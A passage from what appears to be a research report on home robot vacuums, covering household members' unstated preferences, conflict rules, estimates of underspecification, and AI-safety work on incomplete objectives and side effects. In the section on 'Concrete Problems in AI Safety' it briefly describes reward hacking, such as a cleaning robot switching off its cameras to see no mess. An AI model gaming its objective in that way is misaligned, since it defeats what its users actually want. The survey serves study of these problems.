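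Pets can't tell anyone what they expect, and owners interpret their behavior generously. One family Forlizzi studied said their cat sat near the Roomba "to keep it company". The animal's behavior is safer evidence than its owner's interpretation of its feelings. One Swiss dog tried to bite the robot, and another hid behind its owner's feet. If a dog leaves the room every time the robot runs, that is reason enough to try running the robot while the dog is out for a walk.

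Guests may not know that the robot has a camera, or that it starts at seven in the morning next to the sofa bed. In Atlanta, 18 households showed the robot to visitors or relatives within two weeks, so for many guests it was entertainment. The robot affects overnight guests more, but they are unlikely to criticize it to their host.

Four of the Swiss households and seven in Atlanta paid for cleaning. A cleaner may have to work around the robot, empty it or clean what it missed, possibly in view of its camera. Complaining could be awkward because the person who chose the robot is also the cleaner's employer. Where a household keeps its vacuum can also suit one person more than another. One Swiss woman kept her ordinary vacuum in the basement because mainly her cleaner used it, although she found it heavy to carry upstairs herself.

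Neighbors have the least influence. Seven of the 24 Danish households lived in apartments, where running the robot while the flat is empty spares the residents the noise, but neighbors downstairs may still hear it.

### When wishes conflict

The settings in one account therefore don't reveal what a household wants, because some members' wishes are missing and adding them may reveal conflicts. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) defines one kind of conflict as one person preferring an option that another dislikes. In its notation, each person can mark an option +, − or 0, or leave it unmarked. More information can fill in a missing mark, but if one person has marked an option + and another has marked it −, the robot already has both preferences and somebody has to choose between them.

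Software for home robots often has a choice about whose expectations count built into it, without much discussion. *COMMET* (2025), a system for robots that move around and handle objects, covers the case where a second person gives the robot a command during a task. It treats this as one of several conflicts to resolve, and a language model picks the solution based on "the user's preferences", which it learns from five earlier cases. The second person's wishes therefore count only as far as the user would let them. In *MAP* (2025), which tests language models on requests from several people, a care robot serves residents with conflicting schedules in alphabetical order of their names. This rule is easy to understand, but it favors the same people every time.

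Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, write the general problem as choosing the action *a* that maximizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i U_i(a)$$

where *Uᵢ(a)* is how good the action is for person *i*, and *wᵢ* is how much that person counts. Only actions that respect fixed rules, such as who may see private information, are allowed. The formula does not supply the weights. A robot that follows one account's settings in effect gives that person a weight of one and everyone else zero.

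Yang and colleagues tested 26 language models in office scenarios and found that they followed instructions much less reliably when users disagreed. In these scenarios there is a correct answer because a chief executive outranks an engineer, but most homes have no such ranking between adults. The researchers also warn that a model without a rule for settling conflicts may favor whoever words a request most assertively, which would be a bad way to settle disagreements in a family.

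A robot may not follow a priority even when the household has agreed on it. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten models used in robotics on more than 8,000 invented household scenes. In one, a robot can either clean up a slippery spill or comfort a crying woman. By default, the models favored safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. When told to prioritize a value that went against their tendencies, they chose the wrong action about 80% of the time. Language models wrote the scenes and the residents' reactions, so the results are weak evidence of what real families want. But they suggest that a robot might not put a guest's privacy first even if the household had agreed that it should.

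### Two residents and a noisy robot

Suppose Ida and Jonas share a flat. Ida works at home and is on calls all day except for a lunchtime walk. Jonas is out until six and wants a quiet evening. Both want the floor vacuumed, and they score each option from −10 to 10, with zero for leaving the robot at its dock.

| Option | Ida | Jonas | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run at 10:00 | −6 | +8 | +1 |
| Run at 19:00 | +3 | −4 | −0.5 |
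| No run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run at 12:30, during Ida's walk | +4 | +7 | +5.5 |

If Jonas set up the app, he probably considered only the first three options and chose 10:00. Averaging the two scores gives the same result, because his gain is larger than her loss. Giving Ida's scores over a third more weight than Jonas's only shifts the harm to him, because the robot then runs at 19:00. The average also rewards exaggeration, since Ida could keep the robot at its dock by claiming −9 for the morning run. Averaging their favorite times instead of their scores would be worse, because the midpoint between 10:00 and 19:00 is 14:30, when Ida is back on her calls.

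A *veto* rules out any run that either of them scores below zero. Of the first three options, only "no run" survives, so somebody has to vacuum by hand. Vetoes favor leaving things as they are, regardless of who benefits. Something similar happened in the shared Swiss homes, where a single objection could keep a troublesome carpet in place.

A *schedule* adds the option of a run at 12:30, which both of them like. Averaging their preferences also leads to this option, and neither has a reason to veto it. Finding a better option can therefore matter more than choosing the right rule. But newer robots often need well over an hour for a full clean, so a short walk may leave time for only a room or two. The schedule also fails on any day Ida eats at her desk, because she wants the robot to run while she's out.

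A schedule works for noise because people can take turns putting up with it or avoid it altogether. A veto seems fairer for a bedroom camera, since nobody can take back a leaked picture. Perhaps the person affected should decide some settings alone. In *Plural Voices, Single Agent* (2025), a study of a shared home assistant, one participant wanted to lock their settings so that their sister couldn't change them. A lock works well for a person's own room, but in a shared living room it gives control to whoever sets it first.

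Whatever the rule, people who didn't choose the settings need a way to object. A stop button on the robot lets a guest or a child interrupt a run without needing an account, as long as the robot doesn't resume ten minutes later. The robot should also record the stop as a possible objection, so that the main user doesn't mistake it for a fault. A neighbor downstairs can't reach the button and still has to knock on the door. Access alone may not change who gives the instructions, since the Danish partners who sent messages already had a button and the app.

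## Estimating how often preferences go unspecified

No field study has measured how often people leave out something that matters when they instruct a home robot. The studies count households, visits and cleaning sessions, and describe unstated preferences one at a time. Zengin, for instance, sorted 16 owners' remarks into themes, which shows that a problem exists but not how common it is.

The Swiss diaries of Fink and colleagues come closest to showing how often preferences go unspecified. They list 193 robot sessions, but they don't provide a rate per session because nobody asked after each one whether the robot had done something the household didn't want.

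### What to count

"How often" could refer to households, instructions or preferences, and the rates can differ widely.

The share of households with at least one unstated expectation is the easiest measure to collect and the least useful, because it climbs toward 100% the longer researchers watch. Suppose each instruction independently has a 2% chance of omitting something that matters. The chance that a household has made at least one such omission after *n* instructions is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 18% after ten and 87% after 100. Two studies of the same robot in similar homes could report those two figures just because one ran longer.

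The share of instructions that omit something important is more useful to a designer, since it indicates how often the robot will have to guess, but it depends on how "important" is defined. A strict count includes only omissions that led the robot to do something unwanted, while a broader one also includes omissions that could have done so but didn't, such as when a run happened to start just after the baby woke up.

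The share of relevant preferences that people omit shows how incomplete an objective is. Calculating it requires a full list of what the household wants, which researchers have only in a simulation. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses a benchmark called ADAPT, in which a simulated robot does jobs such as making an omelet for a user with a hidden list of preferences ("use non-dairy milk", for example). The score is

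$$\text{PSR} = \frac{p^+}{p^+ + p^-}$$

where *p⁺* is the number of preferences on the list that the robot satisfied and *p⁻* the number it did not. This measures satisfied preferences, not stated ones, but a rate of omission would need the same kind of denominator. In a real home, the list gets longer with every good interview question. It also depends on how finely the researcher divides it. "No noise while anyone is asleep" could be one preference, or one for the night and another for the baby's nap.

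### What the field counts support

All 30 Atlanta households expected to run the robot throughout the home. If a share *p* of all households held that assumption, a random sample of 30 would be unanimous with probability *p*³⁰. This probability is 5% when

$$p = 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.905$$

If the true share were below about 90%, a unanimous result would occur less than 5% of the time, so the 95% lower bound is about 90%. All 13 Danish mower owners altered their gardens, and the same calculation gives a lower bound of 0.05^(1/13), or about 79%.

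Three of the nine Swiss households adopted the robot. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for small samples, gives a range of 12% to 65% for the underlying adoption rate, and the more cautious "exact" method gives about 7% to 70%. These ranges are so wide that they rule out little more than rates near 0% or 100%.

Even these bounds are optimistic, because the formulas assume random, independent sampling. Sung and colleagues recruited households by asking participants to refer others, and friends tend to have similar homes and ideas about robots. If the 30 households were only as informative as 15 independent ones, the lower bound would drop to 82%.

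No formula can correct for how the Danish and Swiss studies recruited their volunteers. The 79% figure applies at best to keen mower owners, and the Swiss adoption rate would presumably be lower among households in general.

None of these counts, including the 90%, measures the share of preferences that people leave unsaid. The Atlanta households were wrong about where they would use the robot, but they hadn't yet given it an instruction, so they hadn't left anything out of one. The robots' limitations also explain part of that mistake and many of the altered gardens, and a household can give up on a robot for many reasons.

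An assumption can also be unstated and correct. Most owners probably assume that a robot vacuum won't drive down the stairs, and its sensors prevent that without an instruction. A study that counts only mistaken assumptions would miss this one.

### Measured rates from nearby settings

The closest measured rate comes from an experiment outside the home. In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) studied instructions for vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and words into robot movements. They showed 50 college students videos of a simulated robot doing 15 tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl or packing food by color. The students then wrote how they would ask another person to do each task, producing 750 instructions.

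Xu and Wu divided each task into events, each with an action, an object and a destination. They classified each part as stated directly, mentioned in a way that depends on the scene, or missing. The share of required parts that were missing rose from 5% in tasks with one event to 26% in tasks with three or more, while the share that students stated directly fell from 89% to 27%. The length of the instructions grew only from 9.1 to 15.8 words.

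These rates are per part, so they give only a wide range for the share of instructions that were incomplete. An instruction for a single event has three required parts, so 5% missing means an average of 0.15 missing parts per instruction. Between 5% and 15% of these instructions were therefore incomplete, depending on whether each incomplete one lacked all three parts or just one. For the longest tasks, at least 26% of instructions were incomplete, and possibly all of them.

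Xu and Wu had the students, who were 20 to 27 years old, write to an imagined person because people may phrase things more literally for a robot. The required parts cover only the task, so an instruction could count as complete without mentioning noise, fragile things or who is asleep. In a home, where these preferences matter, the rate of omission is probably higher.

A human helper would probably have coped with many of these omissions, but robots did worse when details were missing. In simulated tests with generated instructions, the best of three robot models succeeded 38% of the time when the instruction spelled out everything and 27% of the time when it left out the object and destination.

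People also say more than a robot needs. In *Distill*, Li and Porfirio (2026) had 61 people instruct a simulated hospital robot through a website. Of the 31 who chose their own task, only 22.6% used a word such as "then" or "next" to order the steps. The rest may not have cared about the order, so they didn't necessarily omit anything. The other 30 participants had to get ibuprofen to a patient and an X-ray file to a doctor. The assignment required no particular order, yet 76.7% of them used such words.

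Participants then built step-by-step plans, which contained about twice as many actions as the robot needed. Treating every step as a firm wish can be as harmful as missing one. For example, a robot told to take medication to a patient's room might go there even after meeting the patient in the corridor.

Some datasets of ambiguous instructions don't measure how often people are unclear. In *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025), an instruction counts as ambiguous if some step allows several choices and a wrong one may have undesirable consequences. The dataset pairs 1,000 ambiguous kitchen instructions with 1,000 clear versions, so half are ambiguous by design. The shares of each type of ambiguity (42% preferences, 42.5% common sense and 15.5% safety) also reflect how the researchers generated and sorted the tasks, not what people say in kitchens.

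Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, started with 86,052 real questions about pictures and kept 653. Because they removed questions that were easy for AI models, among others, the 653 can't be used to estimate how common unclear questions are. Omissions do matter, though, since stating the missing details raised the tested models' scores by 8 to 22 points.

In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) used a language model to look for underspecified questions in popular question-answering benchmarks. They found that between 16% and more than 50% of questions were underspecified, depending on the benchmark. If the rate varies that much between benchmarks, it may well vary between households and tasks too, and a single average for home robots would mean little.

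Ivanova and colleagues also cite figures for conversations between people, in which clarifications make up about 4% of spontaneous talk and 11% of exchanges where one person is following another's instructions. These figures include only the gaps that somebody noticed and raised. People also ask for clarification when they mishear, so the figures can't be treated as a minimum for omissions.

### What happens to a requirement nobody states

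In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied prompts, the written instructions that developers give language models. They defined underspecification as leaving out essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible. They collected 20 requirements for each of three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products). Every prompt in the main experiment stated ten of the 20, so the researchers set the 50% omission rate themselves.

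In one study, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time in 41.1% of cases. That share was 70.7% for requirements about format but only 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning travelers about the weather. Many household preferences are also conditional ("not while someone is asleep"). The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably guess more of these preferences, but a robot also has to find out whether someone is asleep.

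The result depends on which requirements are on the list. The researchers kept a requirement if at least one of three people considered it important. If they had required all three to agree, the list would have been shorter and the percentages would probably have been different. Researchers studying households face the same choice whenever only one family member cares about something.

Counting failed tasks would miss many cases where a preference went unstated. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on tasks after making part of the instructions vague or removing it. When the goal was unclear or missing, task completion fell by 57.2 percentage points. When a constraint was unclear or missing, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73 points. Similarly, a robot vacuum's app reports a finished run whether or not the noise woke somebody.

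### A study that would measure the rate

A suitable study would start by logging every instruction, including the exact words or command, the time, who gave it and the robot's settings at that moment. An app can supply most of this, but recording button presses on the robot requires a sensor or a diary. Before collecting data, the researchers should decide whether a daily schedule counts as one instruction or a new one each day.

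The researchers would then interview the household within a day. They could use day reconstruction, as Fink and colleagues did, asking people to go back over the events of the day. This would lead up to the robot's run without suggesting an answer. Asking about every instruction would wear people out, so the researchers should draw a few at random each week. If they asked only about runs that had gone wrong, they would overestimate how often preferences go unspecified.

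The interviewer could ask what the person had wanted, whether anything unwelcome happened, and what would have bothered them if it had happened. The last question can reveal wants that the robot satisfied by luck, but it can also lead people to invent some, so researchers should count those answers separately from actual breaches.

The interviews will also change what people say to the robot. Someone who realizes during an interview that she wants it kept out of her home office may tell it so the next day. The researchers could measure this effect by randomly assigning some households to have their first interview after a month and comparing the instructions in the two groups' logs.

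Two coders would then separate specification gaps from capability gaps, using the same questions as for workarounds. The coding scheme in *Consequences and Factors of Stylistic Differences in Human-Robot Dialogue* (2018) makes a similar distinction, separating instructions that lack information from those that are physically impossible and those that misjudge what the robot can do.

The coders should work independently at first. Xu and Wu had two AI models propose labels, which two people then reviewed until they agreed. This saves time, but seeing a proposed label could lead both reviewers to the same mistake.

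Simple percentages can make agreement look better than it is. Suppose two coders sort 20 gaps and agree on 16 of them (80%), and each labels 16 as specification gaps and four as capability gaps. By chance alone they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement, is

$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.38$$

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A result this low means that the coders need clearer rules before anyone relies on their counts.

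Instructions from the same household resemble each other, so a study needs a larger sample than it would if they were independent. If a study samples 20 instructions from each of 40 households, and the correlation between instructions from the same home is 0.1, the 800 instructions carry as much information as 800 / (1 + 19 × 0.1), or about 276 independent ones. For a rate around 30%, the margin of error would be about ±5 percentage points instead of ±3. Recruiting at random from a manufacturer's list of buyers, including those who returned the robot, would improve the estimate more than adding volunteers.

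Finally, the researchers should record how many new preferences appear each week and count changed preferences separately. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), blind people used a guide robot over repeated sessions. One participant at first rejected the idea of delegating to the robot, but later found the robot more effective at asking others to move. This should be counted as a changed preference.

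### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Five households use a robot vacuum for two weeks, and researchers ask about every instruction.

| Household | Instructions | Instructions that omitted something important | Relevant preferences found | Preferences never conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| B | 20 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 14 | 14 | 8 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
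| E | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 18 | 30 | 7 |

Four of the five households (80%) left at least one preference unstated, 18 of the 60 instructions (30%) were incomplete, and seven of the 30 preferences (23%) went unstated. Household C accounts for most of the incomplete instructions because it starts the robot by hand every day after lunch and never tells it to do the kitchen last, when the washing-up is finished. Household D left three preferences out of a single instruction, which adds only one incomplete instruction but almost half of the unstated preferences.

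If C had set a daily schedule and the researchers had counted it as one instruction, the rate by instruction would have fallen to 11% (five of 47), even though the robot did the same thing every day.

Now suppose the coders find that both of B's unstated preferences are capability gaps, because the robot doesn't fit under the sofa and can't handle a fringed rug. The rates for specification gaps alone are then 60% by household, 27% by instruction and 17% by preference.

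The researchers found 21 new preferences in the first week and nine in the second. Suppose they continue for four more weeks and find five, four, four and five more, bringing the list to 48. If the households had never conveyed 11 of these 18 additions, the rate by preference rises from 23% to 38%, even though the households are no worse at giving instructions. Preferences found later are more likely to be unstated, because people can name the obvious ones in the first interview. The weekly number has stopped falling, so the list is probably still far from complete, and the researchers should report 38% as the rate among preferences found by week six.

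## Writing an objective when part of it is missing

The Swiss family ran its robot vacuum at night to keep the children away from it. The family had given it no instruction about sleep, and the noise woke the parents.

A designer who wants the robot to choose when to clean needs a score for each option. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a night run removes 95% of the dirt and a day run removes 90%, because more toys are on the floor during the day. If the score counts only dirt removed, the robot will run at night. Subtracting 0.3 for waking the parents, on a scale where a spotless floor is worth 1, lowers the night run's score from 0.95 to 0.65. The day run still scores 0.90, so the robot will run during the day instead.

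| Run | Dirt removed | Noise cost | Value to the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| At night | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| By day, with the family out | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |

The night run raises the robot's score by 0.05 but leaves the family 0.25 worse off once the 0.30 penalty for noise is counted. Any penalty above 0.05 would reverse the choice, so the designer doesn't need to know its exact size. If the noise wakes the parents on some nights, the night run is better only when that happens on fewer than one night in six (0.05 / 0.30).

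The dirt score is a *proxy objective*, one that covers only part of what the family cares about but stands in for the whole. The noise is a *side effect*, a change the robot causes that its objective neither rewards nor forbids.

Adding a term for noise may not have completed the objective either. Fink and colleagues label this family H7, a household that switched to daytime runs and later stopped using the robot. The label could be a mistake, because they list H7 as having one toddler and living in a flat, but their story about the family includes children and a garden. If the label is right, the family's objective was still missing other parts after the schedule improved.

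### The cleaning robot and the incomplete contract

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) made a fictional office-cleaning robot the standard example of this problem. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving a box across the room, nothing else in the room has any value under its objective, so it will probably knock over a vase in its way. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such accident in advance.

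"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" distinguishes side effects from *reward hacking*, in which the robot raises its score in a way that defeats the purpose. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess could turn off its cameras, and one rewarded for using cleaning supplies could pour bleach down the drain. The noisy night run is not a hack, because the floor did get clean.

Lawyers and economists had already studied a similar problem. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a robot's objective to a contract, which also never covers everything. People can't foresee every circumstance, so in a home some preferences remain undiscovered. Others stay unspoken because writing everything down takes too much effort. Some terms are impossible to describe or check, as with blocked preferences. People also leave gaps on purpose when they expect to know more later,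 which is reasonable for a family with its first robot.

A person hired to carry boxes will walk around a vase even if the contract doesn't mention it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that law and custom add implied terms to the contract. A mover who broke the vase might have to pay for it, lose future work or feel ashamed. A robot scored only on carrying boxes has no implied terms or consequences like these to guide it.

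Economists also found that rewarding what is easy to measure can draw effort away from what isn't. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. For a robot vacuum, this suggests giving less credit for removing the last few percent of dirt. If the family counts anything above 85% as clean enough, the night and day runs tie at 0.85, and giving noise any weight favors the day run. Amodei and colleagues point out that this kind of cap doesn't stop a robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt.

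### Why more optimization can make things worse

The night run was one bad choice. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that a robot can also do steadily more harm as it improves its score. Their model makes these assumptions:

- The person cares about *L* attributes of the world, such as clean floors, quiet and intact belongings, and always prefers more of each.
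- The robot's objective mentions only *J* of them, where *J* < *L*, and always rewards more of those.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so at the limit, more of one means less of another.
- Each attribute has a minimum, and the robot raises its score as far as the limits allow.

Under these assumptions, if the robot settles in a final state, every attribute that its objective leaves out is at its minimum. To see why, suppose the objective leaves out quiet and some quiet remains. The robot could then give up a little quiet, use the freed time to clean a little more, and raise its score, so it has not yet settled.

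That outcome is not always bad for the person, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it becomes arbitrarily bad if two conditions hold. Large changes to the world in any direction must be impossible or undesirable, and some unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns usually produce the first condition, since each extra bit of cleanliness is worth less while each lost bit of quiet matters more.

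An invented example shows the pattern. A family has nine hours at home, and the robot runs for *c* of them, leaving *q* = 9 − *c* quiet hours. The family's value is

$$U = \sqrt{c} + 2\sqrt{q}$$

| Hours the robot runs | Value to the family |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 6.7 |
| 6 | 5.9 |
| 9 | 3.0 |

The family is better off with two hours of cleaning than with none. After six hours, it is slightly worse off than if it had never switched the robot on, but a robot scored only on cleaning continues for all nine hours. The value stops falling at 3 because quiet can't drop below zero hours. An unlimited loss would require something that can get much worse than a noisy day.

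Real robot vacuums rarely come near that end, because the battery runs down, engineers have set a point at which the floor counts as done, and anyone can press the button. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about far more capable AI. It proves that, under certain conditions, a capable enough system given a fixed objective that scores only outcomes will produce catastrophic ones. Under the same conditions, simple or random behavior is safe (a humanoid robot with an untrained controller would just fall over), and limiting the system's abilities by the right amount gives good results. Vacuums have caused little harm partly because they can do so little, so their record is weak evidence that an equally incomplete objective would be safe in a robot with arms.

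Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some remedies work, given further assumptions about how smoothly value and resources vary. One is for the robot to hold every unmentioned attribute constant, so that each gain in its score is a real gain. But the robot would then have to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down.

Another remedy is for the person to check at fixed intervals and either switch the robot off or give it a new objective that mentions whatever matters most at that moment. This guarantees improvement as long as the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person checks. In the nine-hour example, a family that checks every hour would find after the first hour that additional cleaning is worth more than additional quiet (0.50 against 0.35 per hour, at the margin). After the second hour, quiet is worth slightly more (0.38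 against 0.35), so they switch the robot off, close to the best possible moment. If the robot might destroy quiet without cleaning anything, the family can be sure of avoiding a loss only by switching it off at once, which gains them nothing. Combining regular updates with protection of the unmentioned attributes leads to the best possible state, but only if the assumptions behind both methods hold.

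The Swiss parents made such an update after a bad night. They could do so because they had both chosen the hour and been woken up. If one person has the app and another loses sleep, the update may never be made. People also stop paying attention to a robot after a few months, so a review on a fixed date is safer than waiting for complaints.

### Penalizing side effects

A designer could try to protect the unmentioned things all at once by subtracting a penalty for change:

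$$\text{score} = \text{task reward} - \lambda \times \text{change}$$

Here *λ* sets how much task performance the robot gives up to leave things as they are. "Change" is hard to define. If the robot compares the room with how it looked at the start, it will resist changes that people make and might put back a chair that somebody has just moved. Most early methods therefore compared the room with what it would have been like had the robot done nothing, according to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test worlds that includes one for irreversible side effects. But Amodei and colleagues note that doing nothing can also be harmful, for instance if the robot stops while carrying a heavy box.

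A bigger problem for a robot vacuum is that cleaning is itself a change that is hard to reverse. If *λ* is large and dust counts as part of the room, the robot stays at its dock. The designer can exempt dirt, but then has to define it. The definition must include a crumb but exclude a small plastic brick or a scrap of paper with a child's drawing on it, though a vacuum might suck up any of them.

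The penalty would not have covered the noise either. Once the robot stops, the room looks the same as it would after a silent run, but the parents are tired. Unless the robot's description of the home includes who is asleep, there is no change to penalize. Penalties work much better for the accidents people had with mirrors and pet waste, because a broken mirror stays broken and a smear covers more floor than the original mess. Even then, the robot has to recognize a mirror before it can count breaking one as a large change.

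Sometimes the household would accept the damage. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine that the boxes contain medical equipment for trauma patients, in which case nobody cares about the vase. But if the vase is sacred to those patients, they may care very much. A robot with a fixed penalty for damage would treat both cases the same way.

A related idea is to limit what the robot could do, whether or not it plans to do it. Amodei and colleagues would rather a cleaning robot didn't bring a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. The Swiss woman who kept her Roomba away from her Persian carpets applied the same principle herself. The principle is hard to turn into a score, since a robot that loses points for being able to break a vase could avoid further penalties by breaking it now.

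### Treating the written objective as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that a designer writes an objective with certain situations in mind. The objective is good evidence of what the designer wants in those situations and poor evidence elsewhere. The method has four steps.

1. The designer writes an objective that works well in a test setting.
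2. The robot considers many possible true objectives and calculates how well the written one would have served each of them in that setting.
3. It gives more weight to the true objectives that the written one would have served well.
4. In a new setting, it chooses a plan that turns out acceptably even under the least favorable of the objectives that remain plausible.

The second and third steps use the formula

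$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp(\beta V)$$

where *w̃* is the written objective, *w\** the true one and *M̃* the test setting. *V* is the average true value of what the robot does in that setting when it follows the written objective, and *β* is how skilled the robot assumes the designer to be. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible true objective.

Suppose engineers tested the vacuum in a laboratory where nobody slept. One possible objective counts only dirt, and another also subtracts 0.3 for waking someone. Both produce the same behavior in the laboratory, so the test can't distinguish them, and if they seemed equally likely beforehand, they still do. The night run is then worth 0.95 or 0.65, an average of 0.80, while the day run is worth 0.90 either way. If the robot assigned the noise penalty only a 10% chance, the night run would have the higher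 average, 0.92, but planning for the worst case would still select the day run.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in simple simulated maps called Lavaland. The designer had prepared the robot for dirt paths and grass, but 5% of the new terrain was lava. A robot that took its objective literally often drove into the lava, while one that used their method did so less often. In a harder version, the robot had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. With their method, it still mostly avoided the lava, but it did worse when a classifier first labeled everything as a familiar terrain. A vacuum that has to sort every object into a known category could make a similar mistake with something new on the floor.

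The method works only if its list of possibilities includes the right ones. A robot can't give any weight to a penalty for noise if that penalty isn't on the list, and field studies are a good way to find out what the list should include. It also helps to know which options the person had. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, assumes that the designer chose the written objective from a known set. An app's settings are such a set. If an owner can enter only clock times, "22:00" may be the closest they can get to "when the children are in bed", so the robot shouldn't give the exact hour too much weight.

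A cautious robot avoids good surprises too. In the researchers' example, it stays away from an unexpected pot of gold as well as from lava. Homes are full of things that no laboratory had, so a robot that avoided every new rug or toy would leave much of the floor dirty. The Swiss owners were just as cautious about the bathroom, but they then cleaned it with an ordinary vacuum.

### Reading preferences from the home

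A home already contains evidence about what its residents want. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a woman named Alice who asks a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase in its path. Alice has been moving around the room for some time and would probably have broken the vase by now if she didn't care about vases. Since the vase is unbroken, the robot can infer that it should go around it.

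To do this, the robot considers what Alice might have been trying to achieve, simulates how she would have behaved in each case, and calculates how likely she was to leave the room in its present state:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{possible pasts}} p(\text{past ending in } s_0 \mid \theta)$$

Here *s₀* is the room as the robot finds it, and *θ* is a possible set of preferences. The robot picks the preferences that make that state of the room most likely and adds them to the objective Alice gave it.

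Shah and colleagues compared this method with a robot that followed its instructions literally and two that had penalties. One was penalized for any change in the room, and the other for actions that put more future states out of reach than doing nothing would. "Partly" in the table means the robot succeeded only with a small penalty.

| Test | Literal | Penalty on change | Penalty on lost options | Inference from the room |
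|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go around a vase | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leave a moving toy train intact | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pick apples without being asked | No | No | No | Yes |
| Use a battery to keep the train running, as instructed | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Do the same without an instruction | No | No | No | Yes |
| Avoid a vase far from Alice's usual route | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The batteries correspond to the dust. Using one up is a side effect that Alice wants, but both penalties discourage it. The robot that infers preferences from the state of the room sees that a battery is missing and the train is running, and concludes that using up a battery to run the train was acceptable.

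The distant vase shows the method's weakness. Alice's route never took her near it, so the fact that it is intact doesn't show whether she cares about it. Robot vacuums go to many places that people don't, such as under the sofa, and an undamaged charging cable there doesn't show that anyone protected it. Inference did keep the robot from breaking the distant vase when the robot was unsure where Alice had started, because the robot then considered routes on which she could have broken it.

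The results come from small grid worlds in which the robot knew exactly how everything worked. The field evidence suggests several ways inference would go wrong in a home. A robot that saw the stacks of magazines in one Swiss living room would reasonably conclude that their owner wanted them there, but she was happy to see them go. It might also conclude that the man who vacuumed only once a month didn't mind dust, though he ran his robot daily. Whether people do a task depends on how much effort it takes as well as how much they care, and a robot changes the effort.

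The method also assumes that the home reflects only its residents' wishes, which is wrong for homes that people rearranged to suit an earlier robot. In principle, the simulation could include that robot and its limits if somebody recorded them. The robot also could not have learned from any arrangement of furniture that the parents upstairs were light sleepers.

Inferred preferences tend to favor leaving things as they are, while an instruction usually calls for a change. Shah and colleagues added the two together, but suggest that a robot might do better to report the conflict and ask. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the state of a home as one kind of feedback among several. In its example, a robot could infer from a spotless carpet that people avoid walking there. The paper also cites evidence that people reward or punish a robot based on how its performance compares with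 their expectations. Praise from an owner who expected little may therefore be weak evidence of what that owner wants.

### What has followed

*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) extended the vase method to more complex settings by simulating backward from the present state, and concluded that information from that state can't fully replace direct feedback. Newer work therefore combines the state of the home with other evidence. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025), a robot decides where to put things based on where objects are now and how the user arranged them before. This could help with the magazines, since seeing someone put a stack in place is better evidence than finding it there. *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) has a language model learn from instructions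 and from the adjustments people make in daily life, intentionally or not.

Other researchers try to make the inferred preferences readable. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Fashae, Burke and colleagues, 2025) explains arrangements with four reasons: an object fits the space, people use it often, it belongs with related things, or people would expect to find it there. A planner that used participants' own priorities produced arrangements close to theirs. A resident can correct "you keep the pans low because you use them daily" much more easily than a list of numerical weights.

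*Multimodal Large Language Models for Real-Time Situated Reasoning* (Abbo, Lenaerts and Belpaeme, 2026) describes the closest modern counterpart to the night-cleaning case, a robot built on the base of a robot vacuum. The robot takes pictures of the room, and GPT-4o, a language model that also accepts images, decides whether to clean. Its written objective is to keep the home clean "while respecting the homeowner's values". It put off cleaning while someone was watching television, because of the noise, but started when the same person was looking at a phone. It also held back near a restless dog, for the animal's safety and because the noise might scare it.

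Nobody had written a noise penalty for these situations, and the model supplied something like the implied terms of a contract. But this was a demonstration in one living room, with no measured success rate, and the camera could not have seen parents asleep upstairs. The model might have inferred this from the time of day, which it does receive, but it would presumably make the same inference for a family of heavy sleepers who would rather have the floor done overnight. Writing the family's priority into the prompt may not solve the problem either, because the models that Han and colleagues tested often failed to follow a priority that went against their tendencies.

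### A template for a household task

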